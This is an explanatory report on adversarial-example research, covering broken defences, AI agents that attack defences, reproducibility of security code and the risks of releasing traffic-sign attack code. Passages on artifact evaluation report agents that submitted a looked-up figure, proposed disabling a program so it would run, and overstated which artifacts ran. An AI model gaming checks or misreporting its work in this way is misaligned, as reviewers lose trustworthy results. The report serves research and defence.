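### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They could get the source code for each defence, either from a public release or on request.

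Some of the original tests had stopped too early. One defence, which trained several models to disagree with one another, had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the main attacks in its paper took only ten steps. They started from the original evaluation code and weights and tripled the step size, which reduced accuracy to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and after repeated runs and a second type of attack it reached zero. Using the original weights ruled out a badly trained copy as the cause of the drop.

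In another case, the reason a robustness claim was wrong was visible only in the code. A paper on a defence based on error-correcting codes reported 57% accuracy at the usual attack limit, and nearly 40% when the attacker could change each pixel by half the full brightness range. Such a large change can turn any picture plain grey, so the second figure had to be wrong. The paper nevertheless presented the accuracy curve that included this figure as evidence of real robustness. In the code, Tramèr and colleagues found a sequence of logarithms and exponentials that cancel out mathematically but cause large numerical errors when computed. They removed these operations, strengthened the attack and brought accuracy below 5%.

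Reading the code can also rule out a suspected flaw in how a defence was tested. EMPIR combines three models that store their numbers at different precisions, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that its test had neglected the missing gradients. The code showed that the test did approximate them. A different, simple attack on the average of the three models' outputs still reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

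### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every group chooses its own attack, readers cannot compare a robust accuracy of 60% in one paper with 50% in another. AutoAttack addresses this with a fixed set of attacks that users don't have to tune. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), researchers have tested it on more than 50 models, and RobustBench, the reference benchmark in the field, uses it as its standard tool. RobustBench ranks models and offers many of them for download. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten models from its CIFAR10 ranking, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. Such a comparison requires access to the weights, because somebody has to run the same attack on each model.

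The result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack does not adapt to unusual features of a new defence, and its developers describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks. Attack code can also have bugs, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on ready-made attacks without validating them.

The ranking also has limited relevance to road signs. It tests CIFAR10 models against changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels at every pixel, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

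### The Sabre case

Sabre, a defence accepted at the security conference IEEE S&P 2024, filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR10 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against earlier defences.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced this result to one line of the released evaluation code. That line applied BPDA to the filter, replacing its gradient with a rough approximation. But the filter already had a usable gradient, so the approximation only weakened the attack. With the line corrected, accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell below 5%, and it reached zero when the attack took 100 steps instead of seven. Accuracy on CIFAR10 also fell to zero. Sabre's developers accepted this finding but changed the code, and the same thing happened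 three more times.

| Version of Sabre | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | Removed the approximation around the filter | 0% accuracy on both picture sets |
| Rounding step added | Put an approximation around the rounding | Attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR10 and 21% of MNIST |
| Different rounding, with trained CIFAR10 weights | Switched the rounding off while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR10 |
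| Rounding removed | Reversed the direction of the attack's steps | 4% accuracy |

The original paper already contained strong warning signs. It reported about 93% accuracy under changes large enough to turn a picture plain grey. On a set of speech recordings, the model's accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to as much as 95.68% under one. The language model GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a screenshot of the paper and a published checklist.

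Sabre's inventors replied that the filter also removes noise from ordinary recordings, and that a given attack may not find a harmful change even if one must exist in theory. The second point is true, but it is also why a failed attack does not establish robustness.

A reviewer could therefore have rejected the claim from the text alone, but would have needed the code to find the faulty line or measure the true accuracy. The text also misleadingly described Sabre as almost equally robust against adaptive and weak attacks. Its inventors later explained in correspondence that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the strongest of several existing attacks. They had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work.

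The trained weights mattered too. They were not available at first, so for the second attack Carlini trained a CIFAR10 model with the published code. Sabre's inventors objected that this model needed a different adjustment. Once they released their own weights, Carlini broke the released model the same day, which settled the objection.

It is unclear which code produced Sabre's published numbers. Its inventors first said that they had accidentally left rounding out of the release, and later that the version without rounding matched their experiments. When Carlini ran that version with its standard attack, accuracy rose to 100%, compared with the 93% reported in the paper. A group like Alder's could avoid such a dispute by identifying exactly which version of the code produced each result.

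### AI agents as attackers

All of these checks took expert work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work alone. It includes 51 implementations of published defences and 24 defences from a course on the subject. The researchers left out many other published defences because ageing software had stopped them from running. The course's teachers had rewritten the code for the 24 defences to make it easy to analyse.

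An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change each one, and must return altered pictures. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The agent first gets the defence to classify a picture, then to produce a gradient, then tries a single step along that gradient, and then extends this to a full attack. The best agent in the March 2025 version, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences and the second for 22. Single-step attacks worked on 13 and full attacks on 11.

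The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues) reported that several agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what agents can now do. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that coding agents with access to earlier attack methods had devised better ones against a language-model safeguard.

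Tramèr and colleagues had written that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The agents' results weaken that claim, though attacks on some of the defences had already been published and may have been in the models' training data. Giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much, which suggests that little of the agents' success came from remembering published attacks.

In the March version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so Alder's group could easily afford to run an agent on its own defence before publishing. A successful attack would be informative, but a failed one would not show that the defence is sound, especially if the agent never got the code to produce a gradient.

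### Whether a detailed paper would be enough

Some past cases support the objection that a sufficiently detailed paper makes the code unnecessary. Sabre's paper contained enough evidence to discredit its claim, and Athalye and colleagues wrote their own versions of the defences they broke. Readers may also think harder about a defence if they rebuild it than if they only run someone else's code.

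But one of those rebuilt defences, stochastic activation pruning, was implemented incorrectly. It randomly switches off parts of a network, keeping the most active parts with the highest probability. In the original paper, the defence averages its output over several runs, but Carlini, who wrote the 2018 version, left that step out. To restore normal accuracy without it, he had to switch off fewer parts of the network than in the original, which weakened the defence.

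Dhillon, one of the defence's inventors, and Carlini corrected the mistake in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The 2018 attack failed on most pictures against the proper version of the defence, even after 10,000 steps. They then reduced accuracy to 0.1% with a different attack, which computes the gradient as if the network had switched nothing off. The defence was indeed weak, but the original evidence for this was invalid and went uncorrected for two years.

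The paper had included the omitted detail, so a fuller description would not have prevented the error. Dhillon and Carlini write that they found the error only because both groups had released their code. An AI agent that rebuilds a defence from a paper's text could leave out a step in the same way, and without the original code nobody could compare the two versions.

Released code can also resolve ambiguity in a paper. Mixup inference, one of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study, blends each picture with others before classifying it. The main text of its paper describes an adaptive test that averages several finished adversarial examples, while the appendix describes a single attack that averages gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found from the code that the inventors had run the first test, which is much weaker. A proper attack lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the model's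 42.5% without the defence.

In another of the thirteen cases, a defence for speech recognition, the inventors did not release their attack code. Their attack failed on some recordings even with no limit on the noise it could add, so Tramèr and colleagues were sure that it contained an error. The description was good enough for them to write their own attack, which succeeded every time. Without the original code, however, they never found the error that had made the defence seem to work.

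In early experiments, Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the paper as well as the code did not improve its attacks and sometimes made them worse. They attribute this mainly to agents getting stuck before the paper's description could become useful, so the result is only weak evidence about human readers.

### The baselines that everyone reused

A drawback of sharing code is that a convenient model can become the standard test whether or not it is typical. This happened in traffic-sign research with two small classifiers from the early work of Eykholt and colleagues, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for German ones. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, found that research on new attacks still usually relied on these two.

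They compared both models, and a third designed for signs, with five general-purpose image classifiers. They trained all eight on the American and the German pictures, and computed a separate pattern for each trained model. On ordinary pictures, the models were about equally accurate. LISA-CNN was right 99.71% of the time on American signs, and the general-purpose model ResNet18 was right 99.85% of the time.

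LISA-CNN classified a stop sign with an inconspicuous pattern on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign with 95% confidence. ResNet18 made the same error with only 31% confidence, and two other general-purpose models, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetv2, resisted both this pattern and a more visible one. Pavlitska and colleagues concluded that standard models such as LISA-CNN are significantly easier to fool than general-purpose ones.

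The evidence is stronger for LISA-CNN than for GTSRB-CNN. In another test, the team pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. LISA-CNN trained on American signs gave the attacker's chosen label 100% of the time with both patterns. The same design trained on German signs did so 1.71% of the time with the inconspicuous pattern and 39.14% with the visible one. For GTSRB-CNN, also trained on German signs, the rates were 2.71% and 4.62%. The popular pairing of LISA-CNN with American signs therefore seems to be unusually easy to attack. The team did not include the general-purpose models in the camera test, and the computer comparison used only stop signs and 30 speed limits.

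According to the study's footnotes, Pavlitska and colleagues took their LISA-CNN from the code for ShadowAttack, a later attack whose inventors had rewritten the model for newer software, and adapted GTSRB-CNN partly from the same code. Copying a model saves a group time and lets it compare its results with earlier ones, which gives the next group a reason to copy it too. If Alder's pattern fooled LISA-CNN every time, the result could be compared with those of older attacks, but it would reveal little about whether the pattern works on other models.

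Some later studies test more widely. *The Outline of Deception* uses four network designs and a different sign dataset, TSRD, and measures how well patterns transfer between the designs. The DiffSign team tested on eight detectors. Pavlitska and colleagues have released the code for their comparison, so groups that need a baseline can start from it instead of copying LISA-CNN again.

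## How often released code runs, and what it leaves out

LISA-CNN has stayed in use partly because the ShadowAttack researchers rewrote it for newer software. Most research code gets no updates like this, and much of it fails when someone else tries to run it a few years later. Several groups have measured how often this happens.

### From 744 papers to 59 matching results

Olszewski and colleagues reviewed papers from the four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security) from 2013 to 2022 and identified the 744 that trained a machine-learning model and reported its performance. They looked for code in each paper, then searched for the title online and checked the authors' websites. They found one link only in a Twitter thread.

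The team then tried to run everything they had found. They followed the instructions that came with the code and allowed one hour for repairs if it failed. If a model needed training, they trained it for ten hours, regardless of the recommended time. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure, and kept the best outcome when attempts differed.

| Stage | Papers | Share of all papers |
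|---|---|---|
| Papers in the study | 744 | 100% |
| Code found | 298 | 40% |
| Code ran | about 130 | about 18% |
| Code gave the published result | 59 | 8% |

Papers that released no code count as failures in the 8% figure. Of the papers that released code, 20% had code that reproduced the published result and 56% had code that did not run. Only 11 programs ran and produced a clearly different result. The remaining programs ran but lacked an argument, a data file or a usable output, so the team could not tell whether the paper was right. Code that fails therefore leaves a paper's findings unchecked, but it is only weak evidence that they are wrong.

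Many of the failures had simple causes. In 13% of the repositories, the README, which should explain how to use the code, contained only a title. One repository had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its authors had disabled every line of the main program. Another paper reported a gain in speed, but its code printed only "DONE!". Only 17% of the releases included a trained model, and 22% set a fixed split between training and test data.

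The study's time limits mean that its figures somewhat understate how often results can be reproduced. If Alder's detector took three days to train, ten hours of training would probably give a worse detector, and the study would count the paper as not reproduced unless the release included the weights. An expert in the field might also fix in two hours what a newcomer could not fix in one. But longer limits would have added work to a study that already took more than eight person-years. The test was lenient in another respect, because the team did not check whether the code was correct.

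### Whether artifact evaluation helps

USENIX Security introduced artifact evaluation in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues used a permutation test to compare the share of papers with code before 2020 with the share from 2020 onwards. They shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times, and 6.8% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.068). They concluded that the difference was not statistically significant.

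The committees may have had an effect despite that result. The test had only three years of data after the change, and it covered all four conferences although only USENIX Security had a committee in those years. A significant result would also have been hard to interpret, because authors may have been sharing more code anyway. The test measured whether code was available, and the committees may have more effect on whether it runs. Code that had gone through the USENIX committee ran more often, but there was too little of it for a statistical test.

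*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up that gives better evidence, examined 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023. Two of the conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had run committees since 2017, and two without committees, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P, served as a comparison. The team found artifacts for 579 papers (29%) and got 35% of these to run. Only 78 papers, or 3.9% of the total, had an artifact that both ran and was designed to reproduce the paper's results. The earlier study's 8% is not directly comparable because that study covered only machine learning and used a different standard.

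These averages cover a period of large improvement. In 2013 about 3% of the papers came with code, and by 2023 about 50% did. The share of all papers that came with working code rose from 0.8% to 21%. Some of the increase in working code may be due to the code's age, because code from 2023 had less time to stop working before the team tested it.

At ACSAC, artifacts the committee had reviewed ran more often than those it had not, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, too wide to tell whether committee review helped. The results probably differ because ACSAC's reviewers spend a month exchanging problems and fixes with the authors, while WiSec's test what they receive. However, authors choose whether to submit their artifacts for review, and those with tidy code may be more willing, which would make any committee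 look more effective than it is.

Even the highest badge, for reproduced results, does not guarantee that code will keep running. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to use 97 artifacts with that badge from ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS, some from 2020 and the others from a recent year. About 12% had disappeared or lacked essential parts, leaving 85. Another 23 needed hardware or software that few researchers have. The team got 43 of the remaining 62 running within an hour.

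Those 43 make up 44% of the badged artifacts, about the same share as for the mostly unbadged code in the 2023 study. Excluding artifacts that needed special equipment raises the share to 69% (43 of 62), but all 97 had worked for a reviewer at some point. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports that only 23 took less than ten minutes of active effort, and that three had become unusable within four months of their evaluation.

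### Driving-security papers release less

Shen and colleagues looked for the code of each paper in their 2022 survey of research on attacks against self-driving software. They found it for only 7 of the 34 papers from security conferences (20.6%), but for more than half of the papers from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences.

They suggest that the difference comes from hardware. Papers at security conferences are more likely to present direct attacks on a car's sensors, such as firing a laser at its lidar, and a code repository cannot contain the equipment. Only one of the 12 sensor attacks from these conferences came with code. Speech-recognition attacks support this explanation, because they mostly need only a sound file, and half of those published at security conferences come with code.

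Hardware explains only part of the gap. Excluding the 12 sensor attacks leaves 22 security papers, of which 6 (27%) released code, still about half the rate in computer vision. Sign attacks need little more than a printer, but RP2 for detectors, SIB and FTE all appeared without public code.

The survey covers papers from 2017 to early 2022. In the 2025 study, code sharing at the applied security conferences was more common in 2022 and 2023 than in any earlier year, so the rate in driving security may well be higher now. The DiffSign team has promised to release its code, and Pavlitska and colleagues have released theirs, but two groups are too few to establish a trend.

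### How VeriGauge stopped working

A program can stop working even when its own code hasn't changed, because the software it depends on has. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) describe this problem in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*. They wanted to rerun the experiments from a survey of defences with mathematically proven robustness. The survey team had published a toolkit for this purpose, called VeriGauge.

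The team began with a recent graphics card and a current operating system. Some of the packages required by VeriGauge's installation script were out of date or clashed with current software, so the team had to find them by hand. One package contained a Python 2 command that does not work in Python 3. VeriGauge also relied on a part of the machine-learning library TensorFlow that was removed in version 2. TensorFlow 1 does not work with Python 3.8 or later, and current operating systems no longer supply Python 3.7. The team therefore had to install the old Python separately, without disturbing the newer one that the operating system needed.

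VeriGauge then could not use the graphics card because the driver and NVIDIA's supporting software were too new for the program. The team found an older computer with a GTX 1080, the card used for the original tests on handwritten digits, and installed an older operating system on it. The program started but ran out of memory. They set aside 64 GB of disk space as extra memory, and the program got further but then tried to reserve 18.5 GB on the graphics card, which had only 8 GB. In the end, they ran 16 of the original tests.

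Moulton and colleagues compared five accuracy figures for one network with the published ones. Three were within a percentage point, but the other two were lower, at 78% instead of 83.27% and 28% instead of 35.87%. The researchers treat these larger differences as a sign of poor reproducibility and warn that changes in software could widen such gaps.

There may be a simpler explanation. All five of their figures are whole percentages, as one would expect from a test on 100 pictures. With 100 pictures, a model whose true accuracy is 35.87% has a standard error of

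$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3587 \times 0.6413}{100}} \approx 4.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

A result of 28% would then be about 1.6 standard errors too low, which happens by chance fairly often. The drop to 78% would be about 1.4 standard errors. Anyone who reruns a shortened test needs to know how many pictures each figure came from before treating a difference as a failure.

Missing or outdated packages were also the most common problem in the 2023 study, where some repositories from as late as 2022 still used TensorFlow 1. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also had to leave many defences out of AutoAdvExBench because of old software. If a defence no longer runs, nobody can easily test its robustness claim with newer attacks, so the published figure may go unchallenged.

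A container would have avoided much of this trouble. It packages a program with its libraries and most of the operating system, all at the versions the authors used. But a container still depends on the graphics card and driver of the computer it runs on. Authors also sometimes publish only the instructions for building a container, and each build downloads the software again. In the 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues found several such containers that no longer built.

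### What AI agents can repair

AI agents have become good at this kind of repair work. The benchmark CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code, data and README from a published paper, and the agent has to run the code and report particular results. The best score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 51.1%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues corrected errors in the benchmark and tested newer agents. One solved all 39 tasks, and several others solved 38.

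These scores come from code that somebody had already confirmed to work, so they mostly measure whether an agent can rebuild the right environment. Incomplete releases are harder, so Nadgir and colleagues ran another experiment with 20 machine-learning and social-science papers that they had not selected for being reproducible. Five people attempted the papers, using an agent for some and working by hand for others, as randomly assigned. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 manual attempts reached the three-hour limit, but none of the 25 attempts with an agent did. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 attempts.

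The five people had helped write the study, and the papers did not come from security research. The experiment measured speed rather than correctness, because nobody had a verified answer for each paper. This matters because an agent can report success without having reproduced anything. In one benchmark run, an agent found its data folder empty, looked up the paper's results on the web and submitted a figure from a different experiment.

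In a more blatant case, the agent that Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) were developing for *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* proposed disabling an entire program so that it would run without errors. They prevented this by changing the agent's instructions, then tested the agent on 311 papers from the 2023 study. It set up about 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run straight from the accompanying instructions.

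That is a low rate, but the agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. The agent also reported that 69 artifacts ran, although people had got only 23 of these to work without repairs. It may have repaired some of the other 46 and been wrong about the rest, but the figures do not show how many it repaired.

An agent's report is easier to trust if the agent has to record what it changed. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a detailed scoring guide that sorts a reviewer's changes into five levels. For example, installing a missing package is acceptable, but changing the algorithm or how it computes results rules out a badge for working code. Under this guide, disabling the program would have counted as a failure.

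Wu and colleagues had an agent apply the guide to 60 artifacts from software-engineering papers. It chose the same badge level as human reviewers 70.56% of the time and cost an average of about 13 cents per artifact. When it judged an artifact to be functional, the humans agreed 98.55% of the time, but it missed about 29% of the artifacts they considered functional. Such an agent could reasonably do a first check, with a person reviewing everything it rejects.

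These tools can be more useful to authors than to reviewers. Before publishing, Alder's group could give an agent the release on an empty computer and ask it to reproduce the 80%. The agent would probably find most of the missing packages and unclear instructions, and Alder could fix them while the people who wrote the code were still available. The 2023 figures probably understate what a reader could get running today with an agent's help. Agents still cannot recover weights that nobody uploaded or the lighting during a road test.

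### What a repository cannot hold

If every file in Alder's release works, another group can recompute the pattern and count the missed frames in Alder's video. But if they print the pattern and film it themselves, they will probably get a different count, even if nobody has made a mistake.

The first difference comes from the printer, since printers turn the same colour values in the pattern file into slightly different colours. RP2's penalty for colours that print poorly reduces this problem, but those colours vary between printers. Glossy paper can also reflect the sky and wash out part of the pattern. A photograph of the finished print next to a standard colour chart would let another group check how closely their own print matches.

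The camera then changes the colours again as it sets the exposure, corrects the colour balance and reduces noise. The software usually shrinks the picture before the network receives it. A phone filming through a windscreen does all this differently from a car's built-in camera. Alder's group can publish its camera settings and unedited video, but not the image processing inside a commercial car, which is normally closed.

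Papers often give the distance to a sign without giving its size. The width p of a sign in the picture, in pixels, is roughly

$$p = \frac{f\,s}{d}$$

where s is the sign's real width, d is its distance and f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide is 30 pixels wide at 25 metres. A 60 cm sign is only 24 pixels wide at that distance and reaches 30 pixels at 20 metres. If another group uses the smaller sign, or a camera with a wider view, a test "at 25 metres" gives the detector a different task. Publishing the width in pixels for each frame would largely solve this.

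Lighting is difficult to reproduce even when the original group has measured it. Wang and colleagues ran their car tests only on sunny afternoons for this reason. A light meter records the brightness at the sign but not the direction of the sun, which affects where shadows and reflections fall. Someone else can work out where the sun was from the date, time, location and direction of the road.

Repeating a test on a commercial car also requires knowing the car's model and software version. Wang and colleagues had agreed not to reveal which cars they tested, so another group cannot deliberately choose the same ones. Even the same model may not be enough, because a carmaker can replace the sign-reading software in an update, and owners generally cannot go back to the old version. If a later test gives a different result, researchers can at least use a recorded version number to check whether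 the software changed.

### What simulators restore and lose

A simulator lets another group repeat a drive with the same road, speed and weather. It also costs much less than a self-driving research car, which Shen and colleagues price at about $250,000. They built PASS, a platform that runs mainly in simulation. It connects a simulated road to a complete driving system, including the tracking and planning that follow detection, and researchers can insert their own attack or defence. The team promised to release it as open source.

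The PASS demonstration used rebuilt versions of RP2, SIB and an older stop-sign attack called ShapeShifter. A simulated car approached the altered sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of weather and at three times of day, for a total of 45 combinations. ShapeShifter hid the sign from the detector in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. At 10 mph, RP2 and SIB both produced runs of 50 consecutive frames in which the detector missed the sign.

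Despite this, RP2 and SIB did not make the car run the stop sign in any of the 45 combinations. ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph. The car had usually detected the sign from further away, and its tracking software kept tracking it while the detector was failing. At 10 mph, ShapeShifter hid the sign for enough frames in a row that the tracker dropped it. A release with only a detector and a set of pictures could not have shown the tracker's effect.

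Shen and colleagues also checked the simulator by comparing ShapeShifter's detection results in 20 real drives with those in a similar simulated scene. The average correlation was 0.75 and the lowest was 0.62, which they consider good enough for research on such attacks.

The correlation of 0.75 between simulator and road results is encouraging, but correlation only measures whether the two rise and fall together. It could be perfect even if the simulator always put the detection rate 20 points too high. At 0.75, a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 56% of the variation (0.75²). The team also checked only one attack, so a pattern with finer detail or less printable colours might transfer less well from the simulator to the road.

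The simulated car also differs from commercial cars because its tracker used settings recommended in the research literature, whereas carmakers choose their own. In later tests on real cars, rebuilt versions of RP2 and SIB did each fool one car model, at 5 mph. PASS had not tested that speed, and no one could have identified which real cars were vulnerable from its result at 10 mph and above.

Hingun's REAP benchmark places patterns on signs in real street photographs, so the scenes contain lighting and backgrounds that a simulator might get wrong. Anyone with the files can repeat the test exactly. But each photograph captures a single moment, so a detector's mistakes do not show whether a car would have braked. Neither the simulator nor the photographic test uses printed patterns. Alder's group would do best to publish a simulated drive and a photographic test along with the road video,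 and to report the three results separately.

### A release that another group could run

A list of what a release should contain follows fairly directly from the failures above. This one is for Alder's paper and assumes the group has decided to publish everything.

| What to include | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| A numbered, permanently archived copy of the exact code behind the paper, with its address in the text | The 2025 study found 56 broken links, and nobody could tell which code had produced Sabre's results |
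| A finished container, the recipe for building it and a list of exact package versions | VeriGauge's packages had disappeared or clashed, and some containers no longer built |
| The graphics card, driver, memory and running time of the original tests | VeriGauge asked for more memory than the card had, and one program in the 2025 study was still running after ten hours although its authors had promised 30 minutes |
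| Step-by-step instructions with every command written out | 13% of repositories in the 2023 study had a README with nothing but a title |
| The weights of both detectors, with the training code | Only 17% of releases included a trained model, and ten hours was too short to train some of them |
| All sign photographs with their labels, the code that prepares them and a fixed list of training and test pictures | Only 22% of releases fixed the division of the data |
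| One file with every attack setting, including the range and frequency of each simulated change in distance, angle and light | The DiffSign team could not rebuild FTE fairly without these settings |
| One script for each result, which prints the figure along with the number of frames or drives behind it | One program printed only "DONE!", and small samples may explain VeriGauge's differing results |
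| The expected results in a separate file, with an acceptable margin | An agent submitted a figure it had looked up instead of computing one |
| The unedited road video, with the detector's answer and the sign's width in pixels for every frame | Other groups cannot recreate the original drive |
| A test log with the printer, paper, sign size, camera settings, speed, place, time, light and all failed runs, plus the car model and software version if the test used a commercial car | A new print on a different road gives a different result for reasons that nobody can trace |
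| The simulated scene and the settings of its tracker | Attacks that hid a sign from the detector did not make the simulated car run it |

The instructions should also list any changes the code makes to the computer. One program in the 2025 study switched off a security feature of the operating system and left it off, and its README did not mention this.

If Alder's group had only a day to spare, it would do best to start with the weights, the video and the counting script. A reader could use these to check the 80% figure in minutes, without training a model or running a road test. The attack settings should come next, because they are quick to write down soon after the experiment and very hard to guess later.

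Someone outside the group should then follow the instructions on a computer that has never run the code. An agent can do this first, as long as it lists every change it makes. A person should still confirm that the script computes the figure from the video rather than copying it from the file of expected results.

The archived copy will still become outdated. Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts," in which the published version stays frozen while other researchers maintain newer versions that link back to it. For Alder's code, the frozen copy would show how the group got 80%, and a maintained copy would let people test the retrained detector against attacks developed after the paper came out. Whoever updates the code should rerun the original video each time, so that they notice any change in the result before someone mistakes it for a new finding.

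## What released code gives an attacker

A release that any research group can run will also run for someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign. That person can already read the paper, so the only harm that counts against releasing the code is the harm the code adds. This difference is the marginal uplift:

$$U = P(H \mid \text{paper and code}) - P(H \mid \text{paper alone})$$

Here H means that the attacker causes harm, for example by making a car drive through a junction without stopping.

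An attack on sign recognition has four broad stages. The attacker chooses a target, computes a pattern, makes a physical object from it and gets that object to affect a real car. If each p is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones, then

$$P(H)=p_{\text{target}}\times p_{\text{pattern}}\times p_{\text{object}}\times p_{\text{car}}$$

Suppose someone who has only Alder's paper has a 10% chance of computing a working pattern, and someone who also has the code has a 90% chance. Both are sure to find a target, and both have a 30% chance of making a usable print and a 5% chance that the print affects the car that comes along. The chance of harm is 0.15% with the paper alone and 1.35% with the paper and code. The code makes harm nine times as likely but adds only 1.2 percentage points. If the attacker knew of a car that the pattern always fools, the 5% would become 100%,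 and the code would add 24 points.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the uplift from code depends on the stages the code does not affect. The formula also leaves out how many people attempt an attack. With a free program, some people might try who would never have started from a paper.

### Which stages a release shortens

| Stage | Attack code | Trained weights | Finished patterns |
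|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Hardly helps | Help only if a car uses that model or a close relative | Fix the choice of sign in advance |
| Computing a pattern | Saves most of the work | Save training a surrogate model | Replace the whole stage |
| Making it physical | Helps if its settings allow for printing and distance | No help | Help if somebody has tested them in print |
| Affecting a real car | No help | No help | Help only if they have already worked on that car |

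The weights of Alder's detector probably help an attacker least, because anyone can download a standard detector to use as a surrogate, as Wang and colleagues did for their car tests. A finished pattern takes the least skill to use, but its user cannot adapt it when it fails. Attack code takes more skill but can produce a new pattern for a new model.

The most useful item for an attacker may be the line in the test log that gives the car's model and software version. Other researchers need this information to repeat a road test, but if the attack worked, it also identifies a vulnerable car. In the example above, it raised the uplift from 1.2 points to 24. Wang and colleagues withheld it for the cars they tested.

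### A published collection of stickers

At least one paper has already made finished patterns public. Lengyel, Remeli and Szalay (2021) show 27 in an appendix to *A collection of easily deployable adversarial traffic sign stickers*. They write that the stickers require "no special knowledge or precision" to make or use, and that they published the stickers to point out the danger in advance.

Each pattern is designed to cause a particular mistake. In photographs of real signs with printed stickers, the software read a 30 km/h limit as 120 km/h and a priority-road sign as a stop sign. A random pattern on the 30 km/h sign had no effect, which suggests that the sticker's design caused the mistake and that covering part of the sign was not enough. But a photograph of one success does not show how often a sticker works throughout a vehicle's approach to the sign.

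The stickers target a classifier that recognizes 43 types of sign, not a complete car. An attacker who copies one skips the computation and perhaps some of the trial and error with printing, but is no more certain that it will affect a particular car. For example, the finished SIB patterns that the DiffSign team reused rarely fooled any detector except the one used to compute them.

The collection also helps defenders, who can test their own software on the 27 patterns without having to compute them. This benefit is limited too, because a serious test needs a program that searches for new patterns.

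*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes stickers meant to work on any street sign. An attacker with a universal sticker would not need a separate pattern for each sign, so releasing one could help attackers more than releasing a sticker for a single sign. The study tested its stickers virtually on street-view images, but did not test printed stickers or a real car.

### Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

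Marginal uplift measures only what attackers gain. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for comparing that with what defenders gain. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, and whether a fix exists and can spread. They deliberately leave out the non-security benefits of open research.

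One more release of sign-attack code seems to add little, because attackers might get the knowledge anyway by working it out themselves or sharing it with each other. Anyone who understands the optimisation in the RP2 paper could write a version of it, as Wang and colleagues did. Public code also exists for GRAPHITE and for the older RP2 attack on classifiers.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject part of that argument because, if every group justifies publishing by pointing to what the others have published, every group will publish, even if the field would be safer with more restraint. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a conference writing a policy, but it fits a single decision less well, because Alder's group cannot withdraw the GRAPHITE code, and withholding its own would not restore the protection the field has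 already lost. A group that follows their rule may therefore reach a different answer from one that calculates marginal uplift.

Attackers must also be able to use the released material. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to give the most help to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. This zone differs for each part of a release. Code mainly helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, while weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. For Alder's attack, the zone would include someone who can install a Python program but cannot write a loss function for a detector.

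Attack and defence code can also each be useful to the other side. Alder needs attack code to test the retrained detector, and an attacker could use the retrained detector to look for patterns that it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a program that can both write and detect fake news articles. When its developers removed every article that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Releasing a defence can therefore help an attacker somewhat, although outsiders need the defence to check its claimed robust accuracy.

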